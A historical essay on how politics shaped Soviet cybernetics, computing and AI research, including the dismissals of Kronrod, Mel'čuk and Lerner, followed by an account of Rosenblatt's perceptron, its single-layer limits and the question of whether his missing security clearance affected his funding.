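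Soviet scientists were told to "overtake and surpass" Western science, which meant learning from it, and also to "criticize and destroy" its ideology. It was hard to do both at once, and Gerovitch describes two ways they coped. Some "ideologized" science by translating theories into political language, presenting their own as Marxist and their rivals' as the enemy's. Lysenko defeated the geneticists this way. Others "de-ideologized" it by separating a Western theory's facts and mathematics, which they kept as neutral, from its philosophical interpretation, which they gave up to the critics. Physicists used this argument to defend quantum mechanics and relativity. They reportedly escaped a purge in 1949 by pointing out that nuclear weapons depended on both theories.

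Computer specialists chose to keep ideology out of their field, largely by changing its vocabulary. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information". In 1951 a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid even "logical operations", since logic belonged to the philosophers. When Claude Shannon's "Mathematical Theory of Communication" appeared in Russian, the editor renamed it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission". In his preface he called cybernetics a pseudoscience but praised the great scientific and practical importance of Shannon's results. Another editor said openly that he had cut all the "dubious analogies between people and machines" from an American book on computing devices. With these precautions, most Western technical books on computing passed the censor and appeared in Russian within two years.

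The Soviet campaign was almost purely a test of the idea, and it was easy to pass because renaming the same mathematics was enough to get it approved. One Soviet scientist explained that saying "storage" instead of "memory" ruled out the analogies Wiener drew from "memory", though the words "would still have the same meaning". The critics also helped by not attacking the hardware. Even while denouncing cybernetics, they described the computer as a real technical achievement.

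### Did the campaign cripple Soviet computing?

A once-secret report for the Soviet leadership counted 2,319 computers in the United States at the end of 1954 and 10 in the Soviet Union. Some Russian writers blame the campaign against cybernetics for the gap. Korolyuk, a mathematician who was a graduate student in Moscow at the time, claims in the memoir *Rehabilitation of Cybernetics* that the rejection of cybernetics made officials indifferent to developing computers. The editor of the online museum that published the memoir called such claims "very disputable" in an added note.

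The Soviet Union lagged in computing before the press campaign began. In October 1947 Mikhail Lavrentyev, an expert on the mathematics of explosions, warned the Academy that the country risked falling behind in the field. In September 1950 he told the staff of the Academy's computing institute, which he directed, that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans. He may have exaggerated to spur them on, but four months of hostile journalism could not have produced such a lag. The 1950 decree and the growth of Lebedev's laboratory also suggest that officials were not indifferent to computing.

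The count of 2,319 is probably misleading as well, because it covers machines of every type. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh compared only large digital computers. They found 11 in operation and 10 more under construction in the United States, against 3 under construction in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had far too few machines, but their designs were not far behind in quality. Peters judges that the BESM kept level with Western computers for up to two years, and an improved version became the fastest in Europe. American manufacturers quickly found business customers, while the Soviet state built a handful of computers and gave them to the weapons programs.

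Those programs left almost no computer time for anyone else. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko, who worked on the BESM in the mid-1950s, remembered that the nuclear weapons researchers had it by day and the missile designers by night, with "maybe five minutes" for theoretical astronomy. An Academy commission recommended keeping a fifth of the computer time for unclassified science, but its members were all leading defense researchers, and they mostly ignored the recommendation and quarreled over the rest. Eventually the head of the Soviet government reportedly approved lists of calculations every week.

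Secrecy did further damage, for reasons unrelated to cybernetics. In 1949 the engineer Fedor Maiorov wrote the first Soviet textbook on electronic computers, using only material already published in the Soviet Union or abroad. The censors blocked it, and after two years of appeals the party allowed it to appear only as a classified book. The ministry that insisted on classifying it was competing with the Academy to build the first large computer, and Gerovitch suspects that it used secrecy to keep details from its rival. An engineer at the Academy's institute complained in 1955 that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about the ministry's.

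The campaign did narrow the range of uses that people dared to propose for computers. To avoid Wiener's comparisons between machines, brains and societies, Soviet specialists presented the computer as a giant calculator, which left out biology and economics. Some of them disliked this limit. A copy of Wiener's book circulated at the Energy Institute in Moscow, where a small group had built another early computer, the M-1. In 1954 one of its engineers, Mikhail Kartsev, told a meeting that he and his colleagues cared less about military uses than about wider ones. Nikolai Matyukhin, who had led the construction of the M-1, wanted computers to help plan the economy. In 1957 both men moved to air-defense and radar projects, and they built military systems from then on. They moved because the army needed them more, not because of ideology, since cybernetics had been respectable for two years by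 then. Without the campaign, civilian computing might have started a few years earlier, though very few computers were available at the time.

### How the military rescued cybernetics

In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a young army engineer, was looking into military uses for computers at the design bureau that was building the Strela. In its secret library he found a copy of *Cybernetics*, and he decided that cybernetics was "a serious, important science" rather than a bourgeois pseudoscience. Public libraries had removed the book, but military libraries had kept it, so Kitov could read it, though most of its critics had never seen it.

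Kitov persuaded his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov, and drafted an article for the two of them. They then visited Sergei Sobolev at his country house and asked him to co-author it. Sobolev was deputy director of the Institute of Atomic Energy and the chief mathematician of the nuclear weapons program. Peters notes that nobody knows how much Sobolev contributed to the text. His name helped regardless, because philosophers would have had difficulty accusing someone in his position of serving American imperialism.

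The authors took the article to *Problems of Philosophy*, which was still publishing attacks on cybernetics. The editors agreed to print it if the party approved, perhaps expecting a refusal. Party officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but not overnight, and advised them to give public lectures first. Peters dates their first visit to the journal to 1952, when Stalin was still alive, but they gave the lectures in 1953 and 1954, after his death.

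Korolyuk attended one of these lectures, at the Moscow Mathematical Society in the spring of 1954. Kitov spoke first, in uniform, to a packed room. Korolyuk reports that the outcome was clear before the other speakers had begun: "Who dare argue or contradict the man in military uniform." The society supported cybernetics in the same year that the dictionary called it reactionary.

"The Main Features of Cybernetics" appeared in August 1955 and presented the subject as a set of theories about information, computers and automatic control. Peters counts the word "theory" six times in the article's definition of cybernetics. The article gave a whole section to Wiener's comparison between minds and machines, but treated it as a technical matter and played down what it implied for society. It also defended cybernetics on political grounds. It portrayed Wiener as a sharp critic of capitalism, and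 suggested that foreign reactionaries might have arranged the hostile interpretation of cybernetics to mislead Soviet scientists and slow them down.

The second defense in the same issue came from Ernest Kolman, a party philosopher who had long denounced mathematicians. Stalin's government had also sent him to a labor camp for straying from its interpretation of Marxism. In a 1954 lecture, he had asked why capitalists would pay for institutes and international congresses just to discredit the physiologist Ivan Pavlov when they had cheaper ways to make propaganda. If the enemy was spending so much on cybernetics, he reasoned, it must have some value. His article also named early precursors of the field, including the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, the French scientists Pascal and Ampère, and several Russian and Soviet researchers, and credited Wiener with making cybernetics a science.

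Stalin's death made it much safer to argue with the ideologists. The successful test of a thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 also helped by raising the standing of the scientists who had worked on it. These causes are hard to separate, but genetics offers a useful comparison. Geneticists had no comparable military application to cite during the same political thaw, and Lysenko's school remained powerful in biology for another decade. The thaw let scientists defend a condemned field, and cybernetics was accepted early because they could defend it on military grounds.

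### In the service of communism

Military patrons also ran the field once it became respectable. Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral, had received intelligence reports on American electronics in the 1940s and become deputy defense minister for radar in 1953. He asked Kitov for a report on Western computing. The report prompted the ministry to set up three computing centers, and Kitov took charge of the largest. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences created a Council on Cybernetics with Berg as chairman.

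The council became a refuge for work that had been in trouble under Stalin. Geneticists called their subject "biological cybernetics" and described genes as units of hereditary information. Structural linguists, mathematical economists and physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov's school took similar names. These scientists adopted the vocabulary of cybernetics to protect themselves, which was the same reason computer specialists had avoided it a few years earlier. In both cases the research stayed much the same. Gerovitch sees Soviet cybernetics as a movement for reform as well as a science, because its followers used the language of computers to challenge the authorities Stalin had installed in their disciplines.

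Public endorsement followed quickly. In October 1961, just before a party congress, the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume of proposals for using computers in fields from medicine to transport. The congress adopted a program that promised wide use of cybernetics in industry, planning and management, and the popular press began calling computers "machines of communism". Specialists who had worked hard to keep politics out of computing now had a good reason to present their work in political terms.

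The success of cybernetics attracted people who mainly wanted to use its name. By 1967 the council had sections for transportation, chemistry, psychology and justice, among others, and the leading mathematicians could not agree on a definition of the field. Andrei Kolmogorov based cybernetics on information, Lyapunov on set theory, and others on probability or algebraic logic. The information theorist Igor Poletaev protested in 1964 that the field was becoming an "all-encompassing science of sciences" with no subject of its own. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky used the word to mean a muddle, saying "a complete cybernetics" after he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

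Under Leonid Brezhnev, who replaced Khrushchev in 1964, the reforming spirit faded. Officials found that talk of control and feedback suited the existing management system, and Gerovitch writes that by the end of the 1960s cybernetics had become a shallow fashion. Peters thinks its institutions outgrew its ideas. In the 1970s little held them together except the name and an interest in computer models, and in the 1980s "informatics" replaced "cybernetics" as the name. Krushanov writes more favorably that Soviet cybernetics stayed unified for decades, with its own institutes and university departments, while Western cybernetics soon split into computer science, robotics and other specialties. But the name brought official favor, so people had reason to keep it whether or not they had much in common.

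### The networks that ministries would not share

The boldest Soviet plans for cybernetics concerned the economy. In the fall of 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network that civilians could use, and recent research suggests he was the first person anywhere to propose one. He wanted the army's computing centers to do economic calculations as well as military ones. The army rejected the plan, and Kitov lost his post and his party membership.

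It seems more likely that Kitov got into trouble for criticizing the army and asking it to share its computers than for his ideas about managing the economy. In 1961 *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, an official volume, carried an article in which he described the economy as "a complex cybernetic system" and called for a single automated system to manage it. Party leaders would hardly have let him publish it there if they had found the idea dangerous.

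Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the cause with a much larger plan, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. It would have connected computer centers across the country in a hierarchy, so that planners could monitor and direct the whole economy. Peters describes it as a possible means of delivering "Electronic Socialism", according to *How Not to Network a Nation*, a Times Higher Education review of his later book. In theory, OGAS suited a centrally planned economy. In 1970 it reached the Politburo, the party's highest body, where the finance minister opposed it and the members approved only a reduced version.

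Other attempts went no better. In 1963 the government founded an institute in Moscow to work out the economic side of such a system, but gave it only a few rooms. When its first computer finally arrived, the institute had to install it in a local high school. Its first network connected only that machine and one in Leningrad. In the mid-1960s the economists asked the Defense Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. According to Baltic Worlds, the ministry replied, "We are getting as much money for technological development as we ask for." It added that the economists were getting nothing, and that if the two cooperated, neither would get any money.

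Ideology is hard to blame for the failure of these plans. They had an approved label, an admiral's support and a place in the party program, so neither a better name nor a more trusted sponsor would have saved them. Boris Malinovsky, a Ukrainian computer pioneer, argued that cybernetics met resentment because it based management on mathematics instead of Marxism-Leninism. But he added that this contradicted "long-cherished Soviet management methods", and those methods gave ministries control over their own information. An official who supplied honest figures to a central computer would have lost much of that control. Control over information was also a political matter in a planned economy, though it had little to do with anyone's opinions about Wiener or Marx.

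Even with willing ministries, a shortage of computers would have made a national network difficult to build. In 1968 all of Lithuania had nine. But the Defense Ministry's own network suggests that Soviet engineers could connect computers when a well-funded patron wanted them to. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters attributes the contrast with the ARPANET, the American network that went online in 1969, to how institutions behaved. American researchers cooperated with the help of well-managed state subsidies, while Soviet agencies competed with one another.

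In the 1970s each ministry installed its own computer management system, incompatible with the others, and used it to defend its position. Gerovitch reports in Nautilus that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A factory manager who wanted to produce an ordinary flat iron needed more than 60 signatures.

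## What happened to Soviet AI work when its leaders fell out with the state?

Soviet AI work usually survived when its leaders lost their jobs over politics, because colleagues carried it on. By the late 1960s the state favored cybernetics and the armed forces wanted computers, so the authorities punished individual scientists, as they had Kitov, rather than their fields. Alexander Kronrod, Alexander Lerner and Igor Mel'čuk all lost research posts between 1968 and 1976 for signing letters or asking to emigrate. Kronrod's chess program moved to another institute and won a world championship. Lerner's colleagues continued his research, and researchers in Moscow and Montreal kept working on Mel'čuk's theory of language. Machine translation, Mel'čuk's own field, suffered more because the authorities removed whole groups of people from it.

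### The chess program at the physics institute

The mathematician Kronrod ran the mathematical department of Moscow's Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics from 1949. The institute mainly built nuclear reactors. The physicist Boris Ioffe recalls in *Без ретуши* ("Without Retouching", 2004) that officials disliked the institute but tolerated it because they needed the reactors. Its founding director hired people for their scientific ability and ignored party membership.

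Kronrod's department did the physicists' calculations. He also believed future computers would be able to do any logical or mathematical task, and he formed a team to work on AI. According to MacTutor's *Alexander Semenovich Kronrod*, the team started with durak, a Russian card game. Their program couldn't finish a game, because once the spare cards ran out there were too many possible continuations for the computer. The team then switched to chess.

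Chess has the same difficulty. A typical middle-game position has about 20 legal moves, according to Brudno's *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* (2000). Looking three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means evaluating about 8,000 positions, and looking five ahead means 3.2 million. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote that a program could either examine every legal move to a fixed depth or consider only the promising moves, as a person does. In the 1960s a technique called alpha-beta pruning made the full search possible with much less computation. The program stops examining a move as soon as one strong reply shows that it is worse than another already found, and this doesn't change the final answer.

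The institute's M-20 computer had only 24 thousand bytes of memory. In a year-long match that ended in 1967, the Moscow team's program played four games by telegraph against a program from John McCarthy's group at Stanford and won 3–1.

In 1968 Kronrod signed a letter in support of Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a mathematician whom the authorities had sent to a psychiatric hospital for his anti-Communist views. The party reprimanded Kronrod, and the institute dismissed him. Many others were punished for signing protest letters that year. *Extra-judicial political repression, ’68* (1968), a list in the underground bulletin A Chronicle of Current Events, records dismissals and expulsions.

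MacTutor describes the reprimand as an excuse, because the physicists already resented Kronrod for using precious computer time for "playing games". This is plausible because the institute worked mainly on reactors and particle physics. If MacTutor is right, the physicists' objection was to how Kronrod used the computer, but they could use the letter to judge him personally instead. Without the letter, he might still have lost the argument over computer time, but he probably would have kept his job.

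The institute disbanded the laboratory. Most of the staff, led by Vladimir Arlazarov, eventually settled at the Institute of Control Sciences without Kronrod, according to a chronology on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kaissa* page. Georgy Adelson-Velsky, another of the program's first authors, had signed the same letter. He kept working on computer chess, and in 1983 he published a book on the new program's algorithms with Arlazarov and two others. New people also joined, including Mikhail Donskoy, who came to the Institute of Control Sciences in 1970 straight from Moscow State University, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. Kronrod and Adelson-Velsky had taught a well-known seminar on algorithms at the university.

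Arlazarov, Donskoy and Alexander Uskov created the chess program Kaissa at the control institute in 1971. It won all four of its games at the first World Computer Chess Championship in Stockholm in 1974, according to the Computer History Museum. The work survived Kronrod's dismissal because several people already knew how to do it and a second institute took them in.

Kronrod himself left the field. He ran a laboratory at an institute for patent information until he fell out with a new director, then ran another that processed data from exploratory wells. He could still publish. Math-Net.Ru, a Russian index of mathematical papers, lists four articles by him on numerical methods and statistics in the Academy's journal between 1970 and 1973.

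### Mel'čuk and the machine translators

Mel'čuk, one of the founders of Soviet machine translation, joined the Academy's Institute of Linguistics in 1956. Early researchers in the field had fitted their descriptions of language to the small memories of particular computers. In a 1967 article, Mel'čuk explained that this had failed because there was no ready-made theory of language to apply, and linguists had paid little attention to how people understand a text or put a thought into words. Meaning-Text theory was an attempt to fill this gap. It treats a language as a system for converting meanings into texts and back. A translation program built on it would work out what a Russian sentence means and then express that meaning in French.

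In January 1976 *The New York Times* published a letter in which Mel'čuk defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov and the biophysicist Sergei Kovalyov, whom a Soviet court had recently convicted. Two months later his institute's council met to decide whether to renew his post. *Problems in Linguistics, May 1976* (1976), a report in A Chronicle of Current Events, describes the meeting. The director sent Mel'čuk's friends out of the room before Mel'čuk described his five years of work, including more than 40 publications. The deputy director called the academic side "sufficiently clear" and asked about his attendance at political lectures. The chairman of the trade union committee said he would have objected less if Mel'čuk had written to the *Morning Star*, a British Communist newspaper.

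Mel'čuk had signed protests before and then publicly repented. He told the council that he had repented out of fear and added, "I have got tired of being afraid." Nineteen members voted against him and two for him, with three invalid votes. In an open letter in *The New York Review of Books*, he wrote that the letter to *The New York Times* was the only reason the institute explicitly gave for dismissing him. His case is a much clearer example than Kronrod's of a researcher being punished for his politics, because nobody on the council argued that his research was bad or that someone else needed the computer.

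The authorities also tried to keep Mel'čuk's work out of print. The second part of his main book had been with a publisher for years. Soviet officials rejected it as too long for an author with only a junior doctorate, and refused to let a Munich publisher have it because it had to appear in the Soviet Union first. In December 1976, according to the Chronicle's *Extrajudicial Persecution* (1976), a Moscow publisher dropped an introduction to transformational grammar after proofreading because Mel'čuk had translated it. It also dropped an anthology of linguistic research because he was one of the editors.

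Other people working on machine translation also lost their jobs. The Laboratory of Machine Translation at Moscow's Thorez Institute of Foreign Languages was about 20 years old, with 5 permanent employees and about 40 people on contract. Its customers paid enough to cover all the wages and leave a surplus. In March 1976 the rector left six people off the staff list. The Chronicle pointedly notes that one of the six was not Jewish but had taken her husband's surname. When the laboratory's head, Victor Rozentsveig, refused to approve the list and threatened to resign, the rector declared the laboratory closed and told everyone to find other work.

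The official reason for closing the laboratory was that it did not teach, but it had not taught during the 20 years the institute had kept it either. The same rector had earlier made the laboratory end its long association with Mel'čuk. The Chronicle's writers were dissidents and took the linguists' side, but their account gives specific names, dates and contracts, and neither money nor results seems to explain the closure. Meanwhile, the Academy's Russian Language Institute had pushed out ten linguists, including Yuri Apresyan, officially because their work was below standard. According to the Chronicle, all had signed protests, defended those who had, or "defended the defenders".

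Mel'čuk emigrated to Canada and spent 32 years at the University of Montreal. The institute that had dismissed him later made him an honorary doctor, according to *"Meaning ⇔ Text" Theory and the linguistic universe of Igor Mel'čuk* (Ivanova and Larina, 2022). His theory was easy to take abroad because it needed no laboratory and journals in several Western countries had already translated his papers. It then had to compete with Noam Chomsky's approach. *The Meaning Text Model* (Bolshakov and Gelbukh, 2000) still compared the two after three decades and treated Chomsky's as the Western paradigm in computational linguistics.

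Meaning-Text theory gained ground in the Soviet Union in the absence of its founder, Mel'čuk. Soviet linguists who used formal methods had admired Chomsky in the 1960s but lost interest in him over the next two decades. Testelets (2025), in *Noam Chomsky and the Soviet linguistics in the 1970s*, attributes this first to generative semantics, a rival American school, and later to Meaning-Text theory. Mel'čuk's dismissal therefore did not discredit his ideas among the linguists best able to judge them.

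Machine translation was easier to damage than the theory because it needed programmers and computers as well as linguists. In 1987 the Academy's leadership recommended reopening departments of computational linguistics that had closed in Moscow, Novosibirsk, Kiev and elsewhere, as Kirtchik reports in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (2023). Some of those departments may have closed for reasons other than politics.

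### Lerner's seventeen years

Lerner was a founder of optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to a goal as quickly or efficiently as possible. In the 1960s he set up and headed a department for large-scale systems at the institute that later took in Kronrod's group. There he worked with the younger mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis on the "generalized portrait", a pattern recognition method, according to the Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexander Ya. Lerner*.

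In 1971 Lerner applied to emigrate to Israel. He later told journalists that he immediately lost his university and Academy positions and that his daughter lost her place as a postgraduate student, according to JTA's *Esteemed scientist insists every Jew wants to leave USSR*. Such treatment was routine. The Committee of Concerned Scientists' *Irina Brailovsky* (1997) refers to hundreds of Jewish scientists, engineers and doctors who lost their jobs or were demoted after applying to leave. Lerner could be dismissed without anyone examining his research. The institute had recently accepted what was left of a politically compromised laboratory, so it was not especially strict, but it had little choice once he applied to emigrate.

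The government would not let Lerner leave the country until January 1988. In the summer of 1972 he started a seminar for scientists in the same position, on control systems and on mathematical methods in medicine and biology. They called it the cybernetics seminar, according to the Wende Museum's *Seminars*. Foreign colleagues could sometimes help. Lerner took part in the main international AI conference, which the Soviet Union hosted in Tbilisi in 1975, only after a threat to demonstrate there, according to a November 1976 letter in McCarthy's files. The letter is in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. The threat probably worked because the Soviet hosts wanted the conference to succeed. The conference attracted 220 foreign scientists, more than 100 of them American.

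Lerner's former colleagues kept his research going. Vapnik and Chervonenkis stayed at the institute and became internationally known for their theory of statistical learning, which describes when a machine can generalize reliably from examples. Vladimir Burkov, who published a short book with Lerner in 1971 on control systems that include people, later headed a laboratory on the subject at the institute, according to Cliffipedia's *Alexander Lerner*. Lerner took little of this work to Israel. At the Weizmann Institute he worked on an artificial heart, but the materials it needed did not exist.

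### AI as a tool for managers

The state shaped Soviet AI more through what it wanted from computers than through dismissals. The label "AI" first appeared in the Academy's official structure in 1973, when the Academy set up an AI council within its committee on systems analysis. The council's head, Germogen Pospelov, was a retired air force general and a specialist in automatic control. Kirtchik shows that under his leadership AI came to mean methods for controlling systems too complicated to describe fully in mathematics, including the national economy.

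The leading example was "situational management", which Dmitry Pospelov (no relation) developed from the mid-1960s. A seaport or a city has no single goal that a program can optimize, and the people in it make their own decisions. Pospelov therefore wanted machines to represent a situation roughly as a human dispatcher would, with relations such as "very far" and "quite far" instead of exact distances. He and the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin criticized Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, an American program that searched for a path through a maze of given options. They argued that in real problems the machine has to construct the maze first.

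Official philosophy supported the same conclusion. Soviet Marxists held that thinking is a social activity that people develop together over generations, so a computer could help people think but could not think. The engineer and science fiction writer Anatoly Dneprov made a similar argument in a 1961 story. In it, 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass ones and zeros to each other according to fixed rules. They later learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knew what they were doing.

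Historians disagree about how much culture explains the difference between American and Soviet AI. Gerovitch attributed the difference to cultural metaphors, with Americans treating thought as free choice and Russians valuing creativity. Kirtchik finds this misleading and puts more weight on control engineering and the problems of a centrally planned economy. Kirtchik's explanation seems better, because Soviet AI researchers had to persuade officials that AI was useful. Pospelov's colleagues also wanted to distinguish their field from operations research and other competitors for the job of modernizing Soviet management.

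Some of the best Soviet work fell outside this definition. Members of the official program often classed Kaissa as operations research because it searched through moves instead of copying a player's thinking. They were more sympathetic to the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, who had government support for a program that reasoned like a chess master. According to Brudno, it found brilliant attacks in some very hard positions but overlooked a checkmate in two moves. When the programmers fixed that, it failed to capture undefended pieces. Botvinnik never got it to play competitively.

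Vapnik, Chervonenkis and a competing machine learning group under Mark Aizerman also stayed outside the official AI bodies. But they kept their positions at the control institute, and the Academy's cybernetics council had a separate section for work like theirs. Not being recognized as AI researchers harmed them much less than being excluded from an institute would have.

The state's influence also had limits. In 1984 Dmitry Pospelov and Viktor Varshavsky published *The Orchestra Plays without a Conductor*, a popular book on systems that coordinate themselves through local interactions. Applied to society, this idea contradicted central planning, yet a Soviet publisher printed the book. In the related field of decision science, Rindzeviciute likewise finds signs of gradual liberalization in research meant to help the party govern.

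In its 1964 report on Soviet AI, the CIA expected the research to greatly strengthen a centralized state if it succeeded, but it never came close to succeeding. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 people working on AI, while the United States probably had several thousand. He linked the shortage to the country's growing lag in computers and software. Researchers founded a Soviet Association for AI in 1989, when reformers were already turning to the market to coordinate the economy.

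## Did politics end the first neural network program?

Politics probably did not end the first neural network program in the United States. Its leader, Frank Rosenblatt, took part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. A past like his hurt other American scientists in the 1950s, but the Navy still paid for his perceptron. His funding ran short in the 1960s, when nobody could reliably train a network with more than one adjustable layer. Two other groups gave up similar work at about that time, mainly for technical reasons.

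### How the perceptron learned

Rosenblatt's team built the Mark I perceptron, a machine that filled a room, at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, at the end of the 1950s. According to Olazaran, it sensed images with a grid of 400 photocells. Wires connected these largely at random to 512 "association units", each of which could receive signals from up to 40 photocells. The association units sent signals to eight response units, which gave the machine's answer. Only the connections between the association units and the response units could change. A motor turned a dial to set the strength, or weight, of each one.

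A response unit multiplies each signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and switches on if the total reaches a threshold. To train the unit, a trainer shows the machine a picture and checks the answer. If the answer is right, the weights stay the same. If the unit stayed off when it should have switched on, the trainer adds a fixed amount to the weight of every connection that carried a signal. If it switched on when it should have stayed off, the trainer subtracts that amount instead.

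Suppose two connections with weights of 0.2 and 0.3 carry signals and the threshold is 1. The total is 0.5, so the unit stays off. If it should have switched on, a correction adds 0.3 to each weight, raising them to 0.5 and 0.6. The total is then 1.1, and the unit correctly switches on for this picture.

A correction for one picture can spoil the answer to another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. Rosenblatt showed in 1960 that it does if some set of weights gives the right answer for every picture. Marvin Minsky later told an interviewer that he hadn't believed this at first, and that he had "tremendous admiration" for Rosenblatt for guessing it. But the theorem doesn't apply when no such weights exist.

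### What a single layer cannot do

The simplest task that defeats a single layer is "exclusive or". A unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and it should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The unit switches on when its total is at least t, so the four possible inputs impose four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Correct output | Condition |
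|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 < t |
| 1 | 0 | on | w₁ ≥ t |
| 0 | 1 | on | w₂ ≥ t |
| 1 | 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ < t |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t. The first condition makes t positive, so 2t is greater than t, and w₁ + w₂ must be too. But the last condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than t, so no weights and threshold can satisfy all four, however long the training goes on.

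One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. Suppose w₁ and w₂ are both 1 and the output unit's threshold is 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1, so the output unit switches on. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off.

A person can work out these weights in a few minutes, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable rule that a machine could use to learn them. Rosenblatt's rule can correct only the connections that lead directly to the output unit, because the trainer knows what that unit should have done but not what the unit in the middle should have done.

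The Mark I had a middle layer of association units, but their incoming connections were fixed, so it could learn a task only if the random wiring happened to produce useful units. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert worked out how much of a picture such units would have to be connected to. Telling whether the number of lit points is odd or even, which extends "exclusive or" to many inputs, requires at least one unit connected to every point in the picture. Telling whether a figure on a 100-by-100 grid is all in one piece requires units connected to many hundreds of points each.

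Minsky and Papert also gave a short proof that a machine whose units each see only a small patch cannot always tell whether a figure is in one piece. The proof uses a long figure whose ends are too far apart for any unit to see both. The figure starts in two pieces, so the total must be below the threshold. Changing either end alone joins the pieces, so the units watching that end must raise the total to the threshold. If both ends change, both groups of units raise the total and the machine reports a single piece, but the figure is drawn so that it is still in two. This is the same contradiction as in "exclusive or".

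Researchers already knew about most of these difficulties. J. K. Hawkins used "exclusive or" to explain the limits of a single layer in a 1961 review. In his 1962 book, Rosenblatt listed 15 unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier connections and how to separate a figure from its background. He counted the second among "the most baffling impediments" to progress. David Block, a Cornell mathematician who worked with him, replied to Minsky and Papert in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. This was a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it wasn't much use to anyone who wanted a working machine.

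### Rosenblatt's missing clearance

The evidence about Rosenblatt's clearance comes from Marshall Yovits, who handled his funding at ONR. Yovits told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had opposed the Korean War and joined "some sort of a peace movement", and that he never received a clearance as a result. "In those days things were very tight," Yovits said, "but we were able to work with him nevertheless."

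Yovits was well placed to know whether a researcher he funded had a clearance, but he was vaguer about the reason. He didn't name the movement or describe any application or ruling, and he was recalling events from more than 30 years earlier. Rosenblatt was 21 when the war began and finished his doctorate in 1956, so his activism probably dates from his student years, before the perceptron existed. Yovits also had some interest in presenting his office as broad-minded, though its funding of Rosenblatt supports that picture.

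A researcher without a clearance could not read classified reports, attend classified briefings or work on a classified contract, but could still receive government money for unclassified research. Rosenblatt's work for ONR was largely open. He demonstrated it to reporters and published it in journals and a book, so ONR did not need to show him classified material.

The lack of a clearance could still hurt a researcher indirectly. Military offices often wanted machines for secret purposes, and a researcher who could not be told about them would have had more trouble designing for them. In the 1960s an intelligence agency had such a purpose for the perceptron. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) tells the story from declassified CIA papers.

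The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which examined pictures from spy planes and satellites, could not keep up with the film. Its director, Arthur Lundahl, estimated that his staff had worked about 200,000 hours of overtime in one building alone. In March 1963 he asked his head of research, John Cain, whether the perceptron was "something we want to support". Cain wanted a machine to do the first scan of photographs in which nothing had changed, so that people could concentrate on the rest. The center then secretly evaluated the perceptron with help from Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory until January 1966.

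The papers O'Connor found from this project include work by the laboratory's staff but nothing by Rosenblatt. O'Connor's explanation that Rosenblatt had moved to a different area of study by then is doubtful, because people who worked with or near Rosenblatt told Olazaran that he kept working on perceptrons until his last years. Rosenblatt had left Buffalo for Cornell University in Ithaca in 1959, which may be enough to explain his absence. But without a clearance, he could not have joined the secret project even if he had stayed.

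This is the clearest sign that Rosenblatt's lack of a clearance may have hurt him. It also shows how little his politics affected the reputation of his idea. Intelligence officials spent almost three years on his machine, though he could not have read their reports on it. Cain also noted in April 1963 that an Air Force center in Rome, New York, had used the perceptron as the basis for its own work on automatic target recognition.

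### How much money he had and when he lost it

Olazaran believes that ONR was Rosenblatt's main patron and probably his only one. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, put its grants at $40,000 or $50,000, far below ARPA's. He said Rosenblatt never attracted money on ARPA's scale "because he wasn't offering a large pay-off", by which he meant practical applications, and he regarded Rosenblatt's work as "traditional science". He did not cite Rosenblatt's political opinions as a reason.

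Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's Division of Biological Sciences, remembered much larger sums. In July 1971, at a tribute to Rosenblatt, who had drowned in a sailing accident on his 43rd birthday that month, O'Brien said that Rosenblatt had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in research grants" only a few years earlier. He said that the money had "melted like summer snow" and called Rosenblatt "a victim of the Mansfield amendment", which tied Pentagon research money to military use.

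These accounts are hard to reconcile. At $50,000 a grant, Rosenblatt would have needed at least four grants at once to reach $200,000 a year. O'Brien spoke of "agencies" in the plural, but Denicoff said that Rosenblatt had failed to get money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation. Part of the difference may be that the two men were counting different work. By the mid-1960s Rosenblatt was also testing whether memories could be transferred between rats and working on a way to detect planets around other stars. O'Brien, as head of a biology division, would have known about the rat research and may have included it. He may also have been thinking of the early years, when ONR was paying for the Mark I, or he may have exaggerated at a memorial.

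O'Brien spoke soon after the events, and he may have seen the totals for all of Rosenblatt's projects. Denicoff spoke 18 years later, but he knew the funding agencies from inside, including ARPA, which sometimes shared projects with ONR. Rosenblatt's account books would settle the amount, but nobody seems to have found them.

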